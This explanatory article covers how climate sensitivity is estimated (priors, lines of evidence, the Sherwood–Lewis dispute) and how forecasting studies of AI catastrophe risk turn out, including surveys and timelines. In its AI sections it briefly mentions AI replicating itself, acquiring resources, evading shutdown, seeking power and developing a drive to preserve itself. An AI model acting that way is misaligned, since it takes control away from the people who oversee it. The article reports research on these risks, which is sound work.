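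The normal curve is an assumption, though it has some justification, since f is a sum of several feedbacks and sums of independent errors tend toward a normal curve. But the dangerous values of f lie in the upper tail, where the curve's shape is hardest to check. The curve also gives a 0.4% chance to values of f above 1, which would mean runaway warming, and the Earth's long history of fairly stable climates is strong evidence against that. The formula also treats f as constant. If feedbacks get stronger as the planet warms, the real tail could be longer than the calculated one.

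### Flat in sensitivity or flat in feedback

Climate scientists often describe feedbacks by how much extra heat the Earth sends to space for each degree of warming. Call this L, in watts per square meter per degree. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square meter, so the planet comes back into balance when

ECS = 4 / L

An L of 1.3 gives an ECS of 3.1°C. A small L means a sensitive climate, because the Earth has to warm a lot before it sheds the extra heat.

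Suppose two analysts start with no idea of the climate's sensitivity. One treats all values of ECS from 0 to 20°C as equally likely, and the other treats all values of L from 0 to 10 as equally likely. Before seeing any data, the first gives a 70% chance to an ECS above 6°C and the second gives it 7%. The second also gives a 50% chance to an ECS below 0.8°C, though hardly anyone believes it is that low. A flat prior on the rate of disasters raises the same difficulty, because it is not flat on the waiting time between them.

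The two priors differ so much at high values of ECS because the same step in ECS covers less of L as ECS rises. Going from 2 to 3°C covers 0.67 in L, while going from 9 to 10°C covers only 0.044, so a prior that is flat in L gives the first interval 15 times as much probability as the second. In general, its density in ECS is proportional to 1/ECS².

David Frame and colleagues argued in 2005 that the choice of prior should depend on what the analyst wants to forecast, and that an analyst estimating ECS should start with a prior that is flat in ECS. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves replied that such a prior amounts to a strong belief in extreme warming, and that the high upper limits in several published estimates came largely from this belief. They recommended priors that an expert would be willing to defend, which put the 95% limit close to 4°C.

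Their objection matters most when the data are weak. The warming since the 1800s does little to rule out high sensitivities, because pollution particles (aerosols) have also cooled the planet by an uncertain amount. If they offset a lot of warming, the climate could be very sensitive. *Comment on “Opinion”* (Nic Lewis, 2025) reports estimates based on this record alone. A prior that is flat from 0 to 20°C gives a median ECS of 8.5°C and a 95% limit of 18.6°C. That limit exists only because the prior stops at 20°C. With a prior designed to have as little influence as possible, and a correction to the earlier calculation, Lewis gets a median of 4.2°C and a 95% limit that is still high, at 13.7°C.

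### Three lines of evidence

The way around weak evidence is to combine several kinds. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, a 25-author review, used three:

- *Process evidence* comes from satellite observations and detailed models of clouds, water vapor and other feedbacks.
- *Historical evidence* comes from the warming since the 1800s and the heat building up in the oceans.
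- *Paleoclimate evidence* comes mainly from the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and a warm period about 3 million years ago.

"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" (Sherwood et al., 2020) starts with a prior that is flat in each feedback, updates it with the process evidence, and multiplies the result by the probability of the historical and paleoclimate evidence at each value of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). If each of three independent lines of evidence is twice as probable at an ECS of 3°C as at 6°C, the three together are eight times as probable. A line that fits two values equally well doesn't change their relative probability, and the historical record comes close to this for high values of ECS.

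This multiplication accounted for most of the narrowing in the estimate. The process evidence alone gave an L of 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.44. In Roe and Baker's terms, f was about 0.59 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is no more precise than the 0.13 in their example and would leave about a 7% chance of an ECS above 6°C. With all three lines of evidence, Sherwood and colleagues got a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. They found that the ice age provides the strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C.

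The prior matters even with all this evidence. Switching from a prior that is flat in feedback to one that is flat in ECS multiplies the final probability curve by ECS², which quadruples the weight on 6°C relative to 3°C. With the same measurements, this raises the 95% limit from 4.7 to 5.7°C and the chance of an ECS above 4.5°C from about 7% to about 17%. Sherwood and Forest note that switching priors moved the ends of the range as much as leaving out a whole line of evidence.

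The multiplication is also valid only if the errors are independent. Sherwood and colleagues judged the errors to be largely independent, but they used climate models to help interpret all three lines of evidence and warned that a mistake in those models could affect more than one. If two of the three 2-to-1 lines above shared the same error, the combined evidence would favor 3°C by only about 4 to 1.

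Marvel and Webb (2025), who both worked on the review, point out another problem in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*: lines of evidence can produce a narrow range because they conflict. For example, multiplying two normal curves with standard deviations of 0.4 gives a curve with a standard deviation of 0.28, however far apart their centers are. A reader who saw only the final range could take it as a sign of agreement. Sherwood and colleagues found that their three lines of evidence agreed well, but this depended partly on the corrections they applied to each.

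### Lewis's lower estimate

*Important new paper challenges IPCC’s claims about climate sensitivity* (Lewis, 2022) announced a reanalysis that used the same three lines of evidence and nearly the same equations. The median ECS fell from 3.1 to 2.16°C, and the 90% range became 1.55 to 3.2°C. Lewis had changed the prior, the calculation and many of the inputs, so it wasn't obvious which changes mattered. During the review of Lewis's 2025 comment, Steven Sherwood asked for a breakdown, and Lewis added one. The table shows the estimates in °C after each successive change.

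| Change | 5% | Median | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues' baseline | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| New prior and corrected probability calculation | 2.3 | 3.23 | 5.05 |
| Different treatment of carbon dioxide's heating effect | 1.95 | 2.82 | 4.35 |
| Updated historical temperatures and non-aerosol heating | 1.85 | 2.64 | 4.1 |
| Revised ice-age data | 1.7 | 2.48 | 3.9 |
| Revised data for the warm period | 1.65 | 2.36 | 3.65 |
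| Revised feedbacks, mainly clouds | 1.55 | 2.19 | 3.3 |
| Revised historical warming pattern and aerosols | 1.55 | 2.16 | 3.2 |

The new prior raised the estimate. Lewis used a Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of ECS where the data would be more informative. The prior and the corrected calculation together raised the median by 0.13°C and the 95% limit by 0.35°C, each contributing about half. The median then fell from 3.23 to 2.16°C. The change in how Lewis treated carbon dioxide's heating effect accounts for 38% of that fall, and different data account for nearly all the rest. These shares would differ somewhat if Lewis had made the changes in another order, but the prior would still raise the estimate.

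The treatment of carbon dioxide is a question of model structure, and it depends on how ECS is defined. Sherwood and colleagues estimated a close substitute for ECS, based on what would happen in the 150 years after carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled. In a climate model, one can plot each year's energy imbalance against the warming so far, fit a straight line, and extend it to the point where the imbalance is zero. The substitute is half the warming at that point.

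In most models, the points don't fall on a straight line, because the Earth gets worse at shedding heat as the warming spreads to new regions. The fitted line therefore starts too low and understates the initial heating by about 14%. Lewis argues that anyone who takes L from the slope of this line must also use the line's lower value for the heating. Combining the slope with the true heating, as Lewis says Sherwood and colleagues did, overstates ECS by about 16%.

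### The replies

Sherwood and Forest described the "errors" Lewis alleged as differences of opinion about methods and priors that had little effect on the result. They attributed Lewis's low estimate to a selective use of evidence. Their main objection was that Lewis had rejected the possibility of a large *pattern effect*, in which the oceans have so far warmed in places where the Earth sheds heat easily, which would make the climate look less sensitive than it is. They also objected to Lewis's lower estimate of aerosol cooling, and thought that these two choices had let Lewis use the historical record to rule out a high ECS.

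They were wrong about which changes mattered. Lewis's 90% range from the historical record alone was 1.2 to 7.6°C, which rules out very little at the high end. Restoring both of the original assumptions raises the combined 95% limit by only about 0.1°C. Lewis was also right that the 2020 review contained at least one error. It understated the uncertainty in carbon dioxide's effect during a much older warm period by a factor of ten. The review has since been corrected, and the error did not affect its main results.

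Sherwood gave a fuller answer in the open review of *Comment on "Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (Lewis, 2025), an earlier version of Lewis's comment. Sherwood accepted that the 2020 sampling method was probably not optimal and that the 2024 article might have misjudged the importance of the pattern effect, but said that Lewis's prior had mainly narrowed the range. Lewis replied that it had widened the 90% range, from 2.25–4.85°C to 2.3–5.05°C, once the calculation was corrected. In *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research*, Lewis accepts that the original prior was close enough to the Jeffreys prior to do little harm. The two sides therefore argued at length about a choice of prior that made little difference here, although a prior that is flat in ECS would have made a large one.

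Sherwood replied that Lewis's adjustment to the heating effect created an inconsistency instead of removing one, because the 2020 review had effectively taken both the heating and the feedbacks from equilibrium responses. As a check, Sherwood noted that the review's process evidence gave about 3.1°C, the same as the typical climate model. Lewis reran the check with a different set of model averages and got 2.67°C, close to the 2.65°C that the adjustment gives. The review's definition supports Lewis, since it extends a line fitted to the first 150 years. It is less clear that feedbacks estimated from satellites correspond to the slope of that line.

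Sherwood's most serious objection was that the changes to the data were one-sided. Lewis had adopted the IPCC's newer figures only where they would lower ECS, and had reduced the feedback from low clouds without increasing the one from high clouds. Lewis answered that each change should be judged by whether the new figure is better than the old one, and that the studies of high clouds Sherwood cited came out in 2024, too late for the reanalysis. Lewis conceded that the cloud and aerosol revisions are quite uncertain. Restoring the original values for clouds, aerosols and the pattern effect gives a median of 2.34°C and a 95% limit of 3.6°C, still well below the 2020 review's figures.

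Almost every data revision in the table lowers the median. This could be because the original authors tended to choose high values, or because Lewis looked harder for reasons to choose low ones. The table shows how each choice affects the estimate, but someone would have to check the evidence for each input to decide between these explanations.

Skeptical Science's *Climate Sensitivity* raises a simpler objection to the lowest values. The world has already warmed by about 1.5°C, the oceans are still absorbing about 1 watt per square meter, and the total human heating effect is still below that of doubled carbon dioxide. If the human total is below 4 watts, 1.5°C of warming has offset less than 3, so L is below 2 and ECS is above 2°C. If the total is 3 watts, the same calculation gives 3°C. The argument is rough because recent temperatures and ocean heat uptake include natural swings and the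 calculation ignores the pattern effect. But a larger pattern effect would raise the result, so the argument still makes values between 1.5 and 2°C hard to defend.

### How cold was the ice age?

The ice age provides the strongest evidence against a high ECS, but also the main support for one of the highest recent estimates. To estimate ECS from the ice age, researchers divide the cooling by the reduction in heating that caused it, then multiply by the 4 watts per square meter of heating from doubled carbon dioxide. Marvel and Webb compare the values used in the 2020 review with those in a study by Jessica Tierney and colleagues from the same year. In 2023, James Hansen and colleagues estimated an ECS of 4.8 ± 1.2°C, based mainly on an estimate that the ice age was about 7°C colder than the recent past.

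| Source | Cooling (°C) | Lost heating (W/m²) | Simple ECS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues | 5.0 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Tierney and colleagues | 6.1 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Hansen and colleagues | about 7 | about 5.8 | 4.8 |

Going down the table, the ice age gets colder while the loss of heating that explains it gets smaller, and both changes raise the estimate of ECS. Hansen and colleagues get a small figure for lost heating partly because they count natural changes in dust and other aerosols as part of the climate's response, while the 2020 review counted them as a cause. Some of the difference is therefore about what ECS should include. Using the same equation and prior for the first two rows, and allowing for the errors in each, Marvel and Webb get 90% ranges of 1.2 to 3.7°C and 2.6 to 4.7°C.

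More research on ice-age temperatures may not settle the matter, because the result also depends on how analysts combine the studies. Marvel and Webb pooled many published estimates of the cooling and found a 90% range for the average of 4.8 to 5.9°C if the studies may differ for reasons beyond random error, but 4.5 to 4.8°C if they all measure exactly the same thing. They also warn that the Tierney figure may overstate the cooling and understate the uncertainty, because it relies on a single climate model. Hansen's higher sensitivity estimate depends on an even colder ice age, so this doubt applies to it more strongly.

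Analysts must also decide whether a cold planet is as sensitive as a warm one. Sherwood and colleagues assumed that the climate was probably somewhat less sensitive in the ice age. Applying their central correction to the first row raises its ECS from 2.4 to 2.8°C. Marvel and Webb tested whether the ice-age and historical evidence together favor a model with such a correction. With the 2020 review's data, the evidence favored the correction by 1.33 to 1. With the Tierney data, it slightly favored the model without the correction. Neither result is strong enough to settle the choice, so it remains a matter of judgment.

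### Has the tail narrowed?

Recent temperatures are more direct evidence, but they are more useful for estimating warming over the next few decades than ECS. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) used data through 2024 to estimate the *transient climate response*, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. It is smaller than ECS because the deep ocean is still warming at that point. They related this response to recent warming across climate models, then used the observed warming to find its most likely value, 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. The estimate is slightly higher than with data through 2019, and the range is only a little narrower than the IPCC's 1.2 to 2.4°C.

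The range stays wide because models with nearly the same past warming can have very different transient responses. Two of their models warmed by 0.83 and 0.84°C between 1975 and 2024, but have transient responses of 1.33 and 2.48°C, respectively. Sherwood and Forest also caution that climate models share some mistakes, so a relationship that holds across the models may not hold for the Earth. Even if the transient response were known exactly, ECS would remain uncertain, because a sensitive climate can warm slowly if the oceans take up a lot of heat.

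Estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) have narrowed more in the center than in the upper tail. The IPCC's 66% range shrank from 3°C wide in 2013 to 1.5°C wide in 2021, but two-thirds of that reduction came from raising the lower end. Marvel and Webb note that the IPCC had only medium confidence in the upper limit, largely because the lines of evidence did not all support the same limit. Sherwood and colleagues likewise advise more caution about their 90% range than about their 66% range.

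The estimates differ even more when expressed as the chance that ECS exceeds 4.5°C, the old upper limit. The figures below are approximations based on an assumed normal distribution of feedback for Lewis and the 2020 baseline, and of ECS for Hansen and colleagues.

| Estimate | Central value | Chance of ECS above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 2.2°C | 0.4% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, prior flat in feedback | 3.1°C | 7% |
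| Sherwood and colleagues, prior flat in ECS | 3.5°C | 17% |
| Hansen and colleagues | 4.8°C | 69% |

The highest central value is 2.2 times the lowest, but the chances of exceeding 4.5°C differ by a factor of more than 150. The two middle rows differ only in their prior. Lewis's low estimate depends mostly on inputs and the treatment of carbon dioxide, while Hansen's high estimate depends mostly on evidence from the ice age. Better measurements of ice-age cooling could therefore bring the outer estimates closer together, but they would help less in choosing between the middle two unless they also made the evidence against high values much stronger.

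## Surveys and structured debates on AI risk

No catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) has happened, so people who estimate the chance of one have no record comparable to the ice cores and ocean temperatures that climate scientists use. Most published estimates therefore come from asking people for their judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, has also recorded people's estimates before and after long debates with those who disagreed.

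### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's first large project ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the project brought together 169 people to forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these fields, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. They forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams. The organizers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. The table shows the main estimates up to 2100. Its first two rows compare AI experts with superforecasters, while the last two include experts from every field.

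| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |

As with the hurricane models, the estimates were further apart for the more extreme outcomes. Neither group persuaded the other much. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director noted that beliefs about different risks were correlated, so part of the gap may come from how fragile people think the world is rather than from anything specific to AI. The two groups were about equally accurate on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so short-term accuracy didn't obviously favor either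 side.

The organizers also tested how much the answer format matters. Members of the public who gave odds ("1 in so many") put the chance of extinction several orders of magnitude lower than those who gave percentages. Someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is a small number on a familiar scale. Karger says nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very low probabilities, and the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. A stated 0.1% may mean little more than "very unlikely", so one shouldn't read much into the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%. But experts and superforecasters answered in the same format, so the format alone can't explain why one group's estimates were higher.

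### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers blamed the lack of agreement on the participants, suspecting that many superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before and that few of the experts could make the case well. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

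The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them. Because the organizers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart experts are in general.

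Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The skeptics read essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarize the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

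| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170, but argument accounts for little of that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them explained that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

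Part of the gap came from the strict definition, because many skeptics thought AI might kill a lot of people but would struggle to kill everyone. When the question was whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. That reduces the ratio to 32, which is still a large disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: poor engagement or understanding, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and broader differences in worldview.

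They found moderate evidence against the first. At the end, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists mostly matched. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the skeptics' account omitted the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. Still, most participants were satisfied with the other group, and Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

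Scientists who work with their opponents don't always change their minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scientists surveyed described some change in belief and 24% described none, while 41% gave more complicated answers. Such scientists can at least run new studies together, whereas the participants in the AI debate mostly exchanged arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues note that these participants started from different priors and received little new evidence about what AI would do.

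### What a crux can settle

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, events over the next few years should bring their estimates closer together. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the larger risk. The organizers selected the most promising and asked everyone how likely each event was and what their estimate of the larger risk would be if it happened.

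A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. An AI attack that killed a million people would alarm almost anyone, but someone who is sure it won't happen expects to learn nothing from waiting to see. To measure this, let U be the existential catastrophe and C the crux event. The crux's *value of information* is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

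D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose someone gives the catastrophe a 20% probability and the crux event 35%. Their probability of catastrophe would rise to 28% if the crux event happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. By this measure, learning whether the crux event happens would give them about 2% of the information they would get from learning whether the catastrophe will occur. That was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes. The median for each participant's own best crux was about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the skeptics.

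Rosenberg and colleagues used a related measure to see whether resolving a crux would bring two people's views closer. The best-performing crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. The report illustrates this with one pair, the skeptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael.

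| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 if METR made the finding and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22% chance of the finding, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point smaller than the original. The report's figure is 21.48, apparently because it applied a 5.35% reduction, calculated on a logarithmic scale, to the original gap.

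The reduction is small for a reason that applies to any crux. Yael's current estimate is already an average of what she would think after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If Blake agreed with her about the chance of the finding, neither would expect the gap to change in percentage points, provided that she stayed above him either way. The expected change comes almost entirely from giving the finding a lower chance than Yael does:

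(22.2% − 31.5%) × (30.5% − 19.4%) ≈ −1 percentage point

An ideal crux is a question whose answer people disagree about, though they agree on how high the risk would be given each answer. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk at 1% and 40% only because they disagree about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030. Both would put the risk at 90% if it did and below 1% if it didn't, so learning the answer would remove almost all their disagreement. The actual participants in the study found no crux like this.

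The skeptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later moving to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate accounts for the whole 0.1%. The median skeptic said the METR finding would raise their estimate to 1% but gave the finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected agreement came from the case where years passed without the finding and the concerned group became slightly less worried.

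Some answers would push the groups further apart. The concerned group's most informative crux for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic would not have changed their estimate in response. The skeptics' most informative crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Participants probably saw a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence, and the two groups trusted different people.

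These conditional estimates are fragile because participants spent no more than ten minutes on most of them. When the organizers asked about two AI disasters of increasing size, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if they happened was 37% when participants answered quickly and 17% when they spent about an hour on the question. The organizers also asked about each crux separately, so the estimates may understate how much of the gap several surprises together could close.

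### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms, estimating the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in people's reported well-being. Both groups also expected AI to surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group.

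| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each is a separate median.)

The wider range of harms explains much of the closer agreement. Even for the period before 2100, the estimates in this table differ by a factor of less than five, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe. Timing explains much of the rest, because the skeptics expected most of the harm after 2100. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Skeptics thought that some important jobs would need humans for a long time, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

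Despite the 40% and 30% figures, the groups disagreed widely about whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, with medians of 12% and 0.02%. The long-range figures are also limited by the lack of any record of people forecasting accurately over a thousand years. But they do show that the skeptics don't think AI is harmless, as is commonly assumed, and some of them described a 1% risk as high.

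### Slow change or a new species

Rosenberg and colleagues also found a disagreement that goes beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that "the world usually changes slowly", so they thought humanity was unlikely to die out suddenly. The concerned group started from the view that the arrival of a more intelligent species "has often led to the extinction of lower-intelligence species". For example, many of the largest mammals died out after humans spread around the world.

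This is the reference class problem again, with less data than the dam engineers had. Advanced AI would be a new technology and might also be something like a new species. Most technologies have spread gradually and left humanity intact, while humans have been very bad for many other animals. Neither class settles what happens when a technology can act for itself, and analysts could start from a low or a high estimate depending on which class they chose, before looking at any particular AI model.

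The groups also disagreed about long arguments. Skeptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong: people build an extremely capable AI, it acquires dangerous goals, safeguards fail, and it kills everyone. One concerned participant called this "default-success" reasoning, because humanity survives unless every step occurs. The concerned group often listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive instead.

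An estimate of the risk can depend heavily on whether an analyst lists the steps needed for catastrophe or the steps needed for survival. If catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 25% chance given the ones before, the risk is 0.1%. If survival requires five such steps, each with a 95% chance, the risk is 23%. These results are close to the two groups' initial medians, though the participants didn't use these numbers. Neither list is neutral, because the analyst assumes that one missing step is enough to prevent the outcome. An AI that fails to kill everyone at the first attempt might try again, and other safety measures might still work after one fails.

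Rosenberg and colleagues describe these differences as *worldviews*, but several readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned that label. One noted that the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only about AI, which would look more like special pleading than a general way of thinking. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions, because someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the record, while someone who expects a break with it has to offer a theory. A third accepted this but replied that it doesn't make such theories more reliable, since long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

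The study covered only one topic, so it can't distinguish between these readings. To test the worldview explanation, researchers would have to check whether the same people also trust long arguments about other topics, such as economics or pandemics. The correlation between different risks in the tournament offers it some support, and 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* also reports that skeptics generally see the world as more resilient. But a general belief in resilience is different from a distrust of long arguments.

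### Surveys of AI researchers

The 22 participants knew the arguments well, but many people who build AI don't, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

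Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a controllable tool, future systems won't have their own goals, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, AI is an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and escape control. These are correlations between answers, so they don't show that researchers fall neatly into two camps. Indeed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people generally overstate them.

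Respondents who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. About 63% of respondents had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on.

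Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Worried people may also be more likely to read about safety. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that Field also attended. Because they were both well informed and worried, they would strengthen the correlation. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and found no clear effect on their views. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views.

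Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and the larger surveys by AI Impacts, another research group, also had low response rates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited. Even with a large sample, the results overstate researchers' concern if people who worry about AI are more likely to answer, and understate it if worried people avoid the subject.

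Question wording also strongly affected the answers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When the question specified humans' inability to control the AI as the cause, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Respondents also gave very different dates for what sounds like nearly the same achievement. The median was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation.

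The Forecasting Research Institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks the same people repeatedly, which makes changes in opinion easier to see. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. This panel has had wording problems too. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after a critic, writing as titotal, showed that it had misinterpreted a question about what other people would later say.

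### Timelines are a separate question

Most recent forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, rather than whether it will cause a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) forecast when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario "AI 2027", gave much earlier dates for different milestones in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil defended a longer timeline in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month.

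| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Institute's superforecasters | Same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

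These dates refer to different milestones. An AI that replaces the best AI researchers might still be unable to do every lawyer's or manager's job, and full automation presumably includes physical work. Two of the forecasts are easier to compare. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasts differ by a factor of about two or three, far less than the estimates of existential catastrophe do.

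The forecasters didn't have the same evidence either. The institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026, before AI solved several famous mathematical problems. The AI Futures Project published its update in November and relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Its members' forecasts have also moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that three of them moved their dates later during 2025 and two of those moved them earlier again in 2026. By mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described only a slight further shortening.

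Expecting AI to advance sooner doesn't imply a high estimate of risk. The institute's superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than its experts do. Their median year for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics and the concerned group gave powerful AI almost the same chance of arriving by 2100. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by that chance gives a rough risk of catastrophe, if powerful AI arrives, of 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. Neither group's estimate would therefore change much if it were certain that powerful AI would arrive this century.

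Skeptics who think 2100 is too soon for a catastrophe could still see more risk if advanced AI arrived earlier, since there would be more time for things to go wrong. But the 22 participants disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Ten thought that a year of global economic growth above 15% by 2070 would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no effect. Such growth could show that AI had become dangerously powerful or that people had learned to control it.

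### Which cruxes have moved

Most of the cruxes concern events by 2030, and some have already begun to resolve. The table gives the median estimates from 2023, with the concerned group's estimate first in each pair.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event | Risk if it doesn't happen | Risk if it does | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | 10%, 20% | 23.8%, 0.10% | 20%, 0.12% | Happened |
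| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33%, 19% | 21%, 0.10% | 26%, 0.20% | Close |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 17.8%, 0.12% | 30%, 0.20% | Partly met |
| The US requires testing before AI is deployed | 80%, 10% | 21%, 0.10% | 21%, 0.10% | Voluntary so far |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 22.8%, 0.10% | 25%, 1% | Open |

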